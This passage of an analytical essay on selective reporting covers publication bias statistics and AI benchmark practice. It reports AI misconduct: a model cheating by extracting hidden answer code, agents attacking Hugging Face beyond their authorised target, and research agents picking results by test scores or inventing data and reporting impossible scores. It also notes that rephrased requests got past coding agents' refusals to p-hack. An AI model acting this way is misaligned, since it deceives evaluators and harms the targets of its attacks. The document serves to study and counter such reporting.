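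Full plans looked more useful. Among registered trials, the ratio was 1.38 with a plan and 2.09 without one. Results close to the 5% threshold were about 10 percentage points less likely to be significant if the trial had a plan, but results close to the 10% threshold showed no such difference.

This is weaker support for plans than it first appears. The comparison favors plans partly because trials registered without one had an unusually high ratio, higher even than that of unregistered trials. When Brodeur and colleagues included the unregistered trials in the caliper test, trials with plans did no better than unregistered ones. They suggest that differences between the researchers who choose each option could explain this. They also call the comparison of plans exploratory, because it was not part of their own analysis plan.

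If journals required plans, the researchers who now avoid them might write plans too vague to constrain anything. Registered reports make this harder because the journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone has seen the results. Brodeur and colleagues cite evidence from psychology that this format increases the share of results that do not support the hypothesis.

### Does a plan make the evidence stronger?

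Philosophers disagree about whether a plan adds anything to the evidence itself. In *The Problem of New Evidence*, Hitzig and Stegenga (2020) imagine a scientist who tests whether a drug prevents heart attacks. She finds no benefit overall, then none in men, women, younger people or older people, and finally a benefit in young men. A second scientist predicts a benefit in young men, tests only them, and gets the same data for this group. Many people find the second result more convincing, and Hitzig and Stegenga ask whether a Bayesian can agree.

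They start from Bayes' rule for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

They argue that searching through subgroups weakens the evidence by raising P(E), since a benefit was likely to turn up somewhere. But searching also raises P(E | H), because the scientist fits the hypothesis to whatever she finds. The net effect could be to weaken or strengthen the evidence, so in their view p-hacking is sometimes harmless and a plan sometimes hinders discovery.

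They get this result only by describing the first scientist's evidence as a benefit in some subgroup, without saying which. They acknowledge the objection that this throws away information. An evaluator who can see all the analyses can avoid the problem by keeping the full data and adjusting the prior, as Yudkowsky does with hypotheses chosen after seeing the flips.

Suppose that, for both scientists, the data from young men are 16 times as likely if the drug helps only young men as if it helps nobody. Before seeing the data, the evaluator gives a 10% chance that the drug helps exactly one of four groups (young men, older men, young women and older women) and a 90% chance that it helps nobody. With no reason to single out young men, the evaluator assigns them a quarter of that 10%, or 2.5%, and the first scientist's data raise this to about 30%. If the evaluator instead assigns young men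 the whole 10% because of the second scientist's prediction, the same data raise it to 64%.

The plan helps here because it is evidence that the scientist knew something before seeing the data. Hitzig and Stegenga make a similar point with a lottery. If Joe says before the draw that the lottery is rigged in Mary's favour and she then wins, he may know how it was rigged, but if he says so only after she wins, he may just be jealous. Timing makes no difference when there is no such knowledge to reveal. For example, 503 heads in 1,000 flips is equally good evidence that a coin is fair whether someone proposed that it was fair before or after the flips.

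A plan also limits how much searching a reporter could have hidden from an evaluator who cannot see all the analyses. Hitzig and Stegenga think this can work even if the researchers depart from the plan. Their example is Katherine Casey, Rachel Glennerster and Edward Miguel's evaluation of a local government programme in Sierra Leone. The economists listed three hypotheses before the programme began, added eight before analysing the data, and added a twelfth while writing the article. They reported evidence on all twelve and said when they had added each one, so a reader can give the last hypothesis less weight without ignoring it.

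*Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) offers a sceptical answer. If researchers publish their data and materials, other people can find and test any hypothesis the authors left out. Reviewers can also judge a finished study without seeing its results, even if it wasn't preregistered. Open data would expose the first scientist's search through subgroups. But it would not have revealed the 22 negative antidepressant trials that were never published, because readers can't ask for data from a trial they don't know about.

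How much a preregistered analysis plan matters also depends on the evidence metric. Gelman argues in *How is preregistration like random sampling and controlled experimentation* that a p-value is a claim about how the researcher would have analysed different data. Only a plan can guarantee that claim, just as only random sampling can guarantee a survey's stated margin of error. Gelman accepts that a plan's drawbacks can outweigh its benefits, but says that researchers without one should state and defend their assumptions. A plan matters much less to an evaluator who has the complete data and uses likelihood ratios.

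### Have Bayes factors reduced selection?

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether selective reporting declines when researchers switch to Bayes factors. A good test would compare complete sets of studies with the published ones, as Turner and colleagues did, in fields that use each metric. Simonsohn's simulation cannot show how often researchers hack Bayes factors in practice, and the Data Colada survey did not cover which studies authors had withheld.

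Calculating a Bayes factor from a published result does not correct for the selection that led to its publication. *Auditing a Poor Audit of Elderly Priming* makes this criticism of a 2026 article by Costa about a famous psychology experiment, published in 1996, in which students walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Costa estimated a Bayes factor of about 3 in favour of the effect, which would raise a prior of 10% to 25%. The critic objects that a Bayes factor of 3 from a randomly chosen study is stronger evidence than one from a literature selected for exciting, significant results.

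The censored likelihood shows how large the difference could be. Suppose researchers would have repeated the experiment until it gave a significant result and hidden the failures. If the effect is real, each attempt succeeds half the time, and if it isn't, each succeeds 5% of the time. The corrected ratio is

3 × 0.05/0.5 = 0.3

The published result then lowers the probability of the effect from 10% to about 3%, because a real effect would usually have produced a stronger result. We don't know that the original researchers did anything like this, and they reported two experiments, both significant. But the critic cites a review of 70 close replications in social priming, the field this experiment belongs to. None of the 52 replications done without any of the original authors found a significant effect in the original direction.

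### Correcting the published record

When no regulator has kept a complete record, statisticians try to infer the missing results from the published ones. The simplest method is the funnel plot, which plots each study's effect against its size or precision. Results vary more among small studies, so if the disappointing results are missing, the remaining small studies should show larger effects than the big ones.

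The antidepressant trials can be used to test whether funnel plots reveal missing results, because we know what was missing. In *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, visual inspection of the published data showed no funnel plot asymmetry for any of the 12 older drugs, even though 60% of the sertraline trials and 67% of the bupropion trials had unpublished results. A symmetrical funnel plot is therefore poor evidence that no results are missing.

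The p-curve uses only the significant p-values. If there is no effect, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so half of those below 0.05 should also be below 0.025. If there is a real effect, that share should be 89% when each study has an 80% chance of detecting it, and 71% when each has a 33% chance. The analyst can estimate the effect by finding the value that best fits the observed p-values. The number of missing non-significant results doesn't matter, because the calculation divides by the chance of a significant result, as the censored likelihood does.

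The p-curve assumes that all significant results are equally likely to be reported. Suppose researchers studying a non-existent effect run 20 independent tests each and report only the smallest p-value. Among the significant results, 62% will be below 0.025, about the same share as if the effect were real and each study had a 15% chance of detecting it. If the researchers instead stop at the first significant test, the share is 50%, which correctly suggests no effect. The analyst may not know which method the researchers used.

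Selection models are more flexible because they give every result its own probability of publication. Let z be a study's result in standard errors, μ the true effect in the same units, and w(z) the probability that a study with result z is published. The distribution of published results is

f(z | published, μ) = w(z) × f(z | μ) / ∫ w(x) × f(x | μ) dx

The denominator is the overall chance that a study of an effect of size μ is published. If w(z) is 1 for significant results and 0 for the rest, the formula gives the distribution on which the p-curve is based. Brodeur and colleagues calculated their publication ratios with a method that the economists Andrews and Kasy proposed in 2019, which estimates w(z) from the published results. If true effects vary smoothly, a sudden jump in the number of results at the significance threshold suggests that w(z) jumps there too. The method can estimate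 only relative probabilities of publication, because a journal that rejected half of all papers at random would produce no jump.

Once we have w(z), we can estimate the complete record by giving each published result a weight of 1/w(z). Suppose 60 of 100 published results are significant, and significant results are 2.09 times as likely to be published, as in the economics trials registered without a plan. Each non-significant result then stands for 2.09 results, so the share of significant results among all studies is

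60 / (60 + 40 × 2.09) = 42%

We can also use the formula to correct a single result. The table shows the value of μ that best explains a published result of 2.2 or 3.0 standard errors under different reporting rules.

| Assumed reporting rule | Estimate from 2.2 | Estimate from 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| All results are published | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Significant results are 2.09 times as likely to be published | 1.9 | 2.8 |
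| Only significant results are published | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Researchers publish the highest of 20 independent results | 0.5 | 1.3 |

The estimate for the weaker result could be from 0.5 to 2.2, depending on a rule the analyst has to guess. A strong result is safer if journals filter results by significance, but not if researchers chose it as the best of many.

A selection model also assumes that published results are accurate, which fails when authors switch outcomes or methods. In the older antidepressant trials, 37 of the 38 positive trials appeared in some form, compared with 14 of the 36 negative ones, so a positive trial was 2.5 times as likely to appear. Suppose an analyst somehow knew this ratio and used it to weight the 48 apparently positive and 3 negative trials in the journals. The estimated share of positive trials would be

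48 / (48 + 3 × 2.5) = 86%

The correction lowers the published 94% only slightly, leaving it far above the true 51%, because 11 of the trials that looked positive were not.

Statisticians can compare these corrections on simulated studies, where they know the true effect. But they have to choose a reporting rule for the simulation, and a correction should do best when that rule matches the one it assumes. The simulation can't show which rule researchers followed in a real set of papers.

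A new study avoids selective publication if its authors will publish it whatever the result. Brodeur and colleagues cite a comparison of published meta-analyses with large multi-laboratory replications for 15 findings in psychology. The meta-analyses gave significantly larger effects for 12 of the 15, and their estimates were about three times as large on average.

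## Selective reporting in evaluations of AI systems

AI developers publish test scores for their own models, and no regulator holds a complete record of those tests like the one the FDA holds for drug trials. Repeating a test is also much cheaper than recruiting new patients. Published scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, are less objective than they look because they depend on several choices that a developer can make after seeing the results.

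Developers usually train several versions of a model and pick one to submit. They also choose which benchmarks to report, and sometimes which part of a benchmark. The wording of the prompt can change the score a great deal, as can the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory. When comparing its model with a rival's, a developer may carefully tune the settings for its own and run the other on its defaults.

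Most models also give different answers each time, so evaluators have to decide how to count attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem on 30% of attempts. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, and the chance that all ten succeed is 0.3¹⁰, or almost zero. The 97% figure is fair for a programmer who can test all ten attempts and keep one that works, but it would badly mislead someone who has to rely on a single answer.

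### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a request, compare answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their comparisons.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies had tested many versions of a model on the site under anonymous names and then published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 counting those on the site's separate leaderboard for images. Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025, and no academic laboratory tested any. Several of the study's researchers worked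 for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

Part of the gain from picking the highest-scoring version is luck. Suppose all the versions are equally good, and each measured score equals the true score plus normally distributed noise. The table shows how far the highest measured score is expected to exceed the true score.

| Versions tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard deviations of the noise |
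|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

The noise in a model's score shrinks as the number of votes grows. After 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a model's win rate has a standard deviation of √(0.25/3,000), or 0.91 percentage points. Near an even match, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 Arena points, so the noise is about 6 points. The best of 27 equal versions should therefore score about 13 points too high. After 1,000 votes, the excess would be about 22 points.

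Singh and colleagues also tried this on the site with Cohere's models. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and the two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which operates the platform, disputed much of this. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the two scores for the identical model were within the margin of error. That is correct, since the margins were about 20 points on either side. But a developer who submits many versions and publishes the best takes advantage of this kind of error.

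The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, which is a good objection because the gain is proportional to the spread. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions requires a standard deviation of 65 points, whereas 50 points from 20 versions requires only 27. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation above would give 14, and ties between models would reduce that a little, so luck alone could plausibly produce a gain of 11.

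Real versions differ in quality, though, so some of the gain is real. If the true scores have standard deviation τ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the best of 27 versions is expected to score

2.00 × √(τ² + σ²)

above the average version, and a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of this lead is real. With τ = 15 and σ = 6, the lead is 32 points, of which about 28 are real and 4 are luck. LMArena makes a similar point when it argues that any sizeable gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one.

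This is a better defence of the winning score than of the ranking. A developer who submits only one version doesn't get those 28 points, even if its models are just as good on average. The winning version may also be better only at pleasing the people who vote on the site. In April 2025 the platform said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Willison 2025). The platform then added the version that Meta had released to the public.

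Private tests also give developers more of the site's questions to train on. Singh and colleagues found that training a model partly on Arena data raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a separate test with similar questions. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not show a gain on the Arena itself. It also denies favouring large companies, saying that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for.

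LMArena promised some changes, including marking a released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. Under the April 2026 rules of the platform, now called Arena, the score of any model tested before release is preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. If a model gets early publication, its developer must also confirm in writing that it is identical to the public release.

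New votes gradually remove the luck from a score. If the site averages old and new votes, an excess of 13 points falls to 6.5 once there are as many new votes as old ones. But developers can still test many versions, see the results privately and withdraw any version they like. Singh and colleagues had asked the platform to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. Readers cannot make the corrections for hidden attempts described earlier without knowing how many versions were tested.

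### Counting runs in which the model cheated

An evaluator who has every run still has to decide how to score each one. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faced this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

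| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The estimates differ so much partly because a small change in the success rate on long tasks can change the time horizon greatly. Suppose, as a simplification, that the odds of success halve whenever the length of the task doubles. The time horizon is then the length of any task multiplied by the odds of success on it. If a model completes 60% of eight-hour tasks, the odds are 1.5 and the horizon is 12 hours. At 90% the horizon is 72 hours, and at 97% it is about 260 hours.

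Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative, so it was not a neutral compromise. The excluded runs are also unlikely to be a random sample, since a model may cheat most on tasks it can't solve honestly.

METR published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measurement. If it had published only the first, Sol would have looked like an ordinary model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. If METR had published only the last, Sol would have appeared to handle tasks that take a person almost seven working weeks. A company could want to quote the high figure to impress customers or the low one to reassure regulators. METR's usual rule prevents it from choosing a treatment to suit the occasion,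 but doesn't make the estimate accurate. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was probably not far beyond the best existing models.

OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change the post's conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

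### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 the choice of harness made a similar difference to the results of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games without instructions, in which players have to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published Astra's results with two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same basic interface, and the model selects which notes to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise long histories.

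| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The argument for the second harness is that it is closer to how people use the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made this argument in July about GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest parts of a long game. Changing these two settings to match OpenAI's products raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the fairer way to compare companies, and it now reports results from both.

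Someone who saw only the 62.7% would underestimate what Astra can do with the features its customers can use. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a different problem, caused by quoting only the 99.9%. News outlets, including TNW, compared that score with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The two scores differ by 92 percentage points, but 37 of those came from changing the harness. With the Standard harness for both models, the gain is 55 points, which is still very large.

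A high score with a custom harness is also weak evidence of which company has the best model. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, went from scoring 30.2% to completing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

The choice of reasoning effort also made a small difference. According to TNW, OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6%, which matches the Provider Adapter result at maximum effort. The published version gave 99.99%, close to the best result at any effort level. Choosing the best effort level would matter much more with the Standard harness, where the scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%.

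### Safety claims by developers

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing the model's safety tests, risks and safeguards. The developer chooses most of what goes into it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates Sol and two smaller models, Terra and Luna, as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. It rates all three below OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.

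Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the 81-page card doesn't mention that Sol helped to train Luna. OpenAI had advertised elsewhere that this help saved its researchers several weeks, but someone who relied on the card would have missed it. Sol's help is relevant to the rating but may not change it, since a model can save time on one project without greatly accelerating research overall.

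A safety result can also look stronger than it is if readers don't know how the developer designed the test. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it described a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI based the test on a July 2026 incident in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

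A rate of 0% is more reassuring when it comes from more runs. A model that misbehaves 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect record over 20 runs, as would a model that misbehaves 1% of the time over 300 runs. A fall from 48% to zero is unlikely to be luck unless there were very few runs. However, OpenAI knew about the incident when it built the test, so the improvement may not extend to situations unlike it. The comparison would also be unfair if Astra had safeguards that Sol lacked.

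TNW, citing *Fortune*, also reports that five figures in OpenAI's announcement of Astra changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy found that the system card gave "barely any details" about this test and omitted the number of questions. Some of the other changes favoured Anthropic's models. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel told *Fortune* that scores often change in the last hours before a launch because the model, test harness and grading are still changing. That may well explain the edits, but readers cannot distinguish a late correction from a search for a better number unless the company says what it changed.

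Safety researchers have similar freedom when they score a model's answers. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly more generally. In such tests, another language model usually scores each answer, and answers on one side of a threshold count as misaligned. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and different rules for scores exactly on the threshold, and the share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A developer could accurately report the low figure, and a critic could accurately report the high one.

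Gupta and colleagues also trained a model on harmless but unusual material, such as unpopular tastes in art. Between 4.5% and 5.9% of its coherent answers were classified as misaligned after this training. A study that reports a 6% rate after harmful training without such a comparison may be measuring little more than the effect of unusual training data.

A common reporting format does not reveal what developers leave out. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) is a system for presenting results from many sources in one format, but it covers only the published record. Even the developer may not have the relevant evidence, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

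### AI research agents as reporters

AI systems can now run experiments and report the results in papers. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. It used a newly invented task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not have seen the answers during training.

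Machine-learning researchers normally develop a method on training and validation data and use separate test data only once, at the end. Choosing among methods by their test scores is a form of selective reporting, because the best score is partly due to luck. To see whether the systems did this, Luo and colleagues gave each one five finished experiments, ranked in the same order on all three kinds of data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before.

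| System | Best experiment chosen, original scores | Best experiment chosen, reversed test scores | Worst experiment chosen, original scores | Worst experiment chosen, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82% | 31.5% | 0% | 49% |

("Best" and "worst" refer to the training and validation results.)

The test scores influenced both systems, The AI Scientist v2 much more strongly. This doesn't require intention to deceive, because each system has a step that rates experiments, and that step had access to the test results. The size of the resulting error depends on the number of test items. If five methods are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the one with the highest score will appear about 0.5 percentage points too accurate on 10,000 items, but about 5 points too accurate on 100.

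The systems were less consistent in other choices. When Luo and colleagues asked The AI Scientist v2 to choose from 20 datasets, it picked from the easiest fifth 18% of the time. This rose to 47% when they also showed it the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four datasets on the list. Neither system appeared to favor the more flattering of two accuracy measures, though the order in which the instructions listed them affected the choice.

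Both systems sometimes used only part of the data, or made up new data, without saying so in the paper. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test items, so an honest score should not have been much above 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs.

Readers would struggle to notice these problems. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to identify papers whose results had been selected after the fact. Given only the paper, it flagged 32% of the affected papers and 25% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 1.3. Given the code and a log of every experiment as well, it flagged 67% of the affected papers but still flagged 27% of the others, a ratio of 2.5. If half of all papers were affected, a flag would be correct 56% of the time when based on the paper alone and 71% of the time when based on the full record.

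Newer agents may report less selectively. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents, mostly running Claude Opus 4.8, six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer questions from two unpublished papers. They read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents tended to start with attractive claims and drop them when the results were negative. But this evidence comes from only five runs, including two pilots, and the agents knew that reviewers would grade their work. A complete log also doesn't guarantee a sound analysis, since one reviewer thought that the results in his paper came from "post hoc choices".

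People can also use AI to search for the result they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) warns that researchers who analyse data with a language model can try many configurations and report only one. Ordinary preregistration offers little protection, because researchers can run the analysis on an available model before registering the plan. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to look for valid reasons to remove a date from an experiment. It cites work by Asher and colleagues in which requests rephrased this way got past coding agents' refusals to p-hack.

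Developers can also be selective about which of their agents' papers they report. Kirgis and colleagues note that a company can submit many AI-written papers for peer review and announce only the acceptances. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 will be accepted. Peer review is noisy enough to make this worthwhile. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The AI Scientist v2 avoids this problem by disclosing that its developers submitted three papers to a workshop and that one scored above the acceptance threshold.

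## Rules that make a metric harder to manipulate

Readers can judge The AI Scientist v2's one successful paper fairly because its developers also disclosed the other two. Evaluators can't usually count on this, but they can set rules that force the reporter to disclose more or that limit the reporter's choices. These rules work with any evidence metric, though each blocks only some tactics.

### A register of every attempt

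The most basic rule requires reporters to record each attempt in a register before seeing the result, and to add the result later, whatever it is. They can then no longer repeat an experiment until it succeeds and present the success as the only attempt. The evaluator knows how many attempts there were and can correct for them, for example by dividing the best of 20 e-values by 20.

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) includes a register of its experiments. Each entry gives the date the researchers fixed the protocol and what came of the experiment. Two entries record null or unsupportive results, and another lists an experiment the researchers planned in August 2026 but had not run. Most entries also contain part of a hash, a short code computed from the protocol file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, so anyone who noted the hash at the time can check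 whether the protocol has changed.

A hash doesn't show that the register is complete. Researchers who keep their own register could write 20 protocols, hash them all, and show only the one that worked. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes recording benchmark scores on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers copy, through a "commit and reveal" procedure. In such a procedure, participants first publish a hash and later reveal what it stands for, so nobody can quietly withdraw a commitment. But a participant could still try the test in private and commit only after a good result. A register is hardest to evade when every attempt must go through it, as when the benchmark's operator runs every test.

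The rule also needs to define an attempt. A programmer may start a test ten times before the software works, and listing every crash would make the useful entries hard to find. One workable definition is any run on the test items that produced a score the reporter could see. Software can record these runs automatically, so keeping the list takes little effort even for a team that runs hundreds of tests a day.

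Even a complete register may not make a p-value valid. Gelman points out in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* that researchers who ran a single analysis might have run another, for example by excluding other cases, if the data had been different.

### Worst-case bounds for missing results

An evaluator who knows how many results exist can work out how much the missing ones could matter. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks, and a developer reports that its model passed 27 of the 30 tasks shown. The reported pass rate is 27/30, or 90%. If the model failed all 20 missing tasks, the true rate is

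27/50 = 54%

and if it passed them all, the true rate is

(27 + 20)/50 = 94%

The evaluator can be sure the true rate lies in this range without knowing why the results are missing. The range is always as wide as the share of missing results, which here is 20/50, or 40 percentage points.

A wide range can still be enough to make a decision. A buyer who needs a pass rate of 50% can accept this model, since even the worst case is above that. A buyer who needs 80% would have to believe that the model passed at least 13 of the 20 missing tasks. That buyer could run some of the missing tasks to narrow the range. If the model passes 4 of 10, the range becomes 31/50 to 41/50, or 62% to 82%.

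Acting on the lower bound also gives the reporter a reason to disclose every result. Reporting another pass raises the bound, and reporting another failure does not change it, because the evaluator had already counted that task as a failure. However, this rule penalizes honest reporters who lost results by accident, because the evaluator treats a result lost in a computer crash the same way as a hidden failure.

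We can bound a likelihood ratio too. The five flips HHHHH gave a ratio of 12.9 in favour of the coin that lands heads 5/6 of the time. Each hidden flip could have multiplied the ratio by anything from 1/3 to 5/3. With one hidden flip, the full ratio is between 4.3 and 21.4. With three, it is between 0.48 and 60, so the full ratio could favour the other coin. Some quantities, such as the money a product saves, have no natural limits, so the evaluator has to assume a worst case.

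All these bounds depend on knowing the total. A developer can evade them by describing the 30 reported tasks as the whole test.

### Auditing for omissions

To find out whether a report is complete, an evaluator can compare it with an independent log. Suppose there were 100 runs and the reporter left out 10. The evaluator picks 20 runs at random from the log and looks for each in the report. The audit fails only if all ten omitted runs are among the 80 that the evaluator didn't pick, which has a probability of

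80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × … × 71/91 = 9.5%

The chance of finding at least one omission is therefore about 90%. The table gives the chance for other numbers of omissions and checks.

| Runs omitted out of 100 | Chance of detection with 20 checks | Chance of detection with 50 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 36% | 75% |
| 5 | 68% | 97% |
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% |

With a large log, the chance of detecting omitted runs depends on the share omitted rather than the total number of runs. About 230 checks give a 90% chance of catching a reporter who left out 1% of the runs, whether there were 10,000 runs or a million. Small audits therefore work well against a reporter who has to hide many failures to look good, but badly against one who needs to hide a single disastrous run.

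The evaluator must draw the sample from the log. Every run in the report will normally also appear in the log, so a sample drawn from the report would find no omissions. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that an independent evaluator rerun 2% of submitted results. These reruns would help catch false or irreproducible scores, but they can't reveal a result that nobody submitted.

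Several parties could keep a log of AI test runs. The benchmark's operator is the most natural choice if the tests run on its platform. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents design computer hardware, records every session in full, including the tools the agent used, the files it changed and how the session ended, so that readers can trace a score to the run that produced it. When academics test a commercial model over the internet, the model's provider can log each request. A developer that rents its computers could ask the cloud company to confirm how much computing it used, though this would not show which tests the developer ran. When a developer tests its own model on its own machines, no outside party can log the runs unless the developer lets an evaluator observe them.

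The log itself can also have gaps. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes software that makes records of AI agents' runs tamper-evident, so that later changes can be detected. During its evaluation, the developers found that it had failed to record three whole categories of evidence while appearing to work normally. They noticed only because they compared the records with a list of everything that should have been in them.

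### Averaging the attempts

An evaluator can also ask for the average score of all attempts instead of the best. If the attempts are equally good versions of a model, the average isn't biased upward as the best score is, and it is much less noisy than any single score.

The same approach works for e-values, since the average of any number fixed in advance is also an e-value, even if all the analyses use the same data. Suppose one of 20 analyses gives an e-value of 20 and the others give 0.5 each. The average is

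(20 + 19 × 0.5)/20 = 1.5

which is slightly more than the 1 we get by dividing the best by 20. If these numbers were likelihood ratios from 20 independent experiments on the same two hypotheses, the evaluator should multiply them instead. The result would be about 26,000 to 1 against the claim.

The average score of a developer's prototypes may not be useful to a customer, who will use only the final model. The developer can instead choose the best version on one set of questions and then test only that version on another set. The second score includes the real improvement from choosing the best version, but not the luck that may have raised its score on the first set.

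A reporter can still manipulate an average by choosing which cases to include. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) gives the example of New York State, which published hospitals' death rates for heart surgery. Hospitals responded by avoiding severely ill patients. Suppose a hospital sees 80 mild cases and 20 severe ones, and surgery cuts the death rate from 5% to 1% in mild cases and from 50% to 20% in severe ones. If the hospital operates on everyone, 4.8% of its surgical patients die. If it turns away the severe cases, its published rate falls to 1%, but six more of the 100 patients die.

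Truong and Koyejo recommend comparing results with what would have happened without the treatment. Under this rule, operating on everyone earns credit for saving 9.2 lives, while operating only on mild cases earns credit for saving 3.2. If the estimates of what would have happened are unbiased, this removes the incentive to turn patients away. They see the same problem in AI evaluation, where a developer can raise its average by dropping the hardest benchmarks.

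### Fixing the plan in advance

Preregistration blocks a reporter from choosing the hypothesis, threshold or exclusions that suit the data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for studies that treat language models as experimental subjects. Researchers specify the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, and how they will handle malformed answers and refusals. They can adapt the experiment as it runs if they state the rule beforehand, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy exceeds 90%.

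Researchers often find good reasons to change a plan, so the rule should let them change it openly. For *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers hashed the plan before collecting data and had a program check the hash whenever anyone changed the project's files. If they find a flaw after running an experiment, they leave the original plan in place for readers to see. *IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether models withhold medical information, includes a table comparing the registered analyses with those actually run. The plan had excluded empty answers, but the researchers counted those from GPT-5.2 as serious omissions. They disclose that under the registered rules, the result would have been significant for five of the six models but not for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.08).

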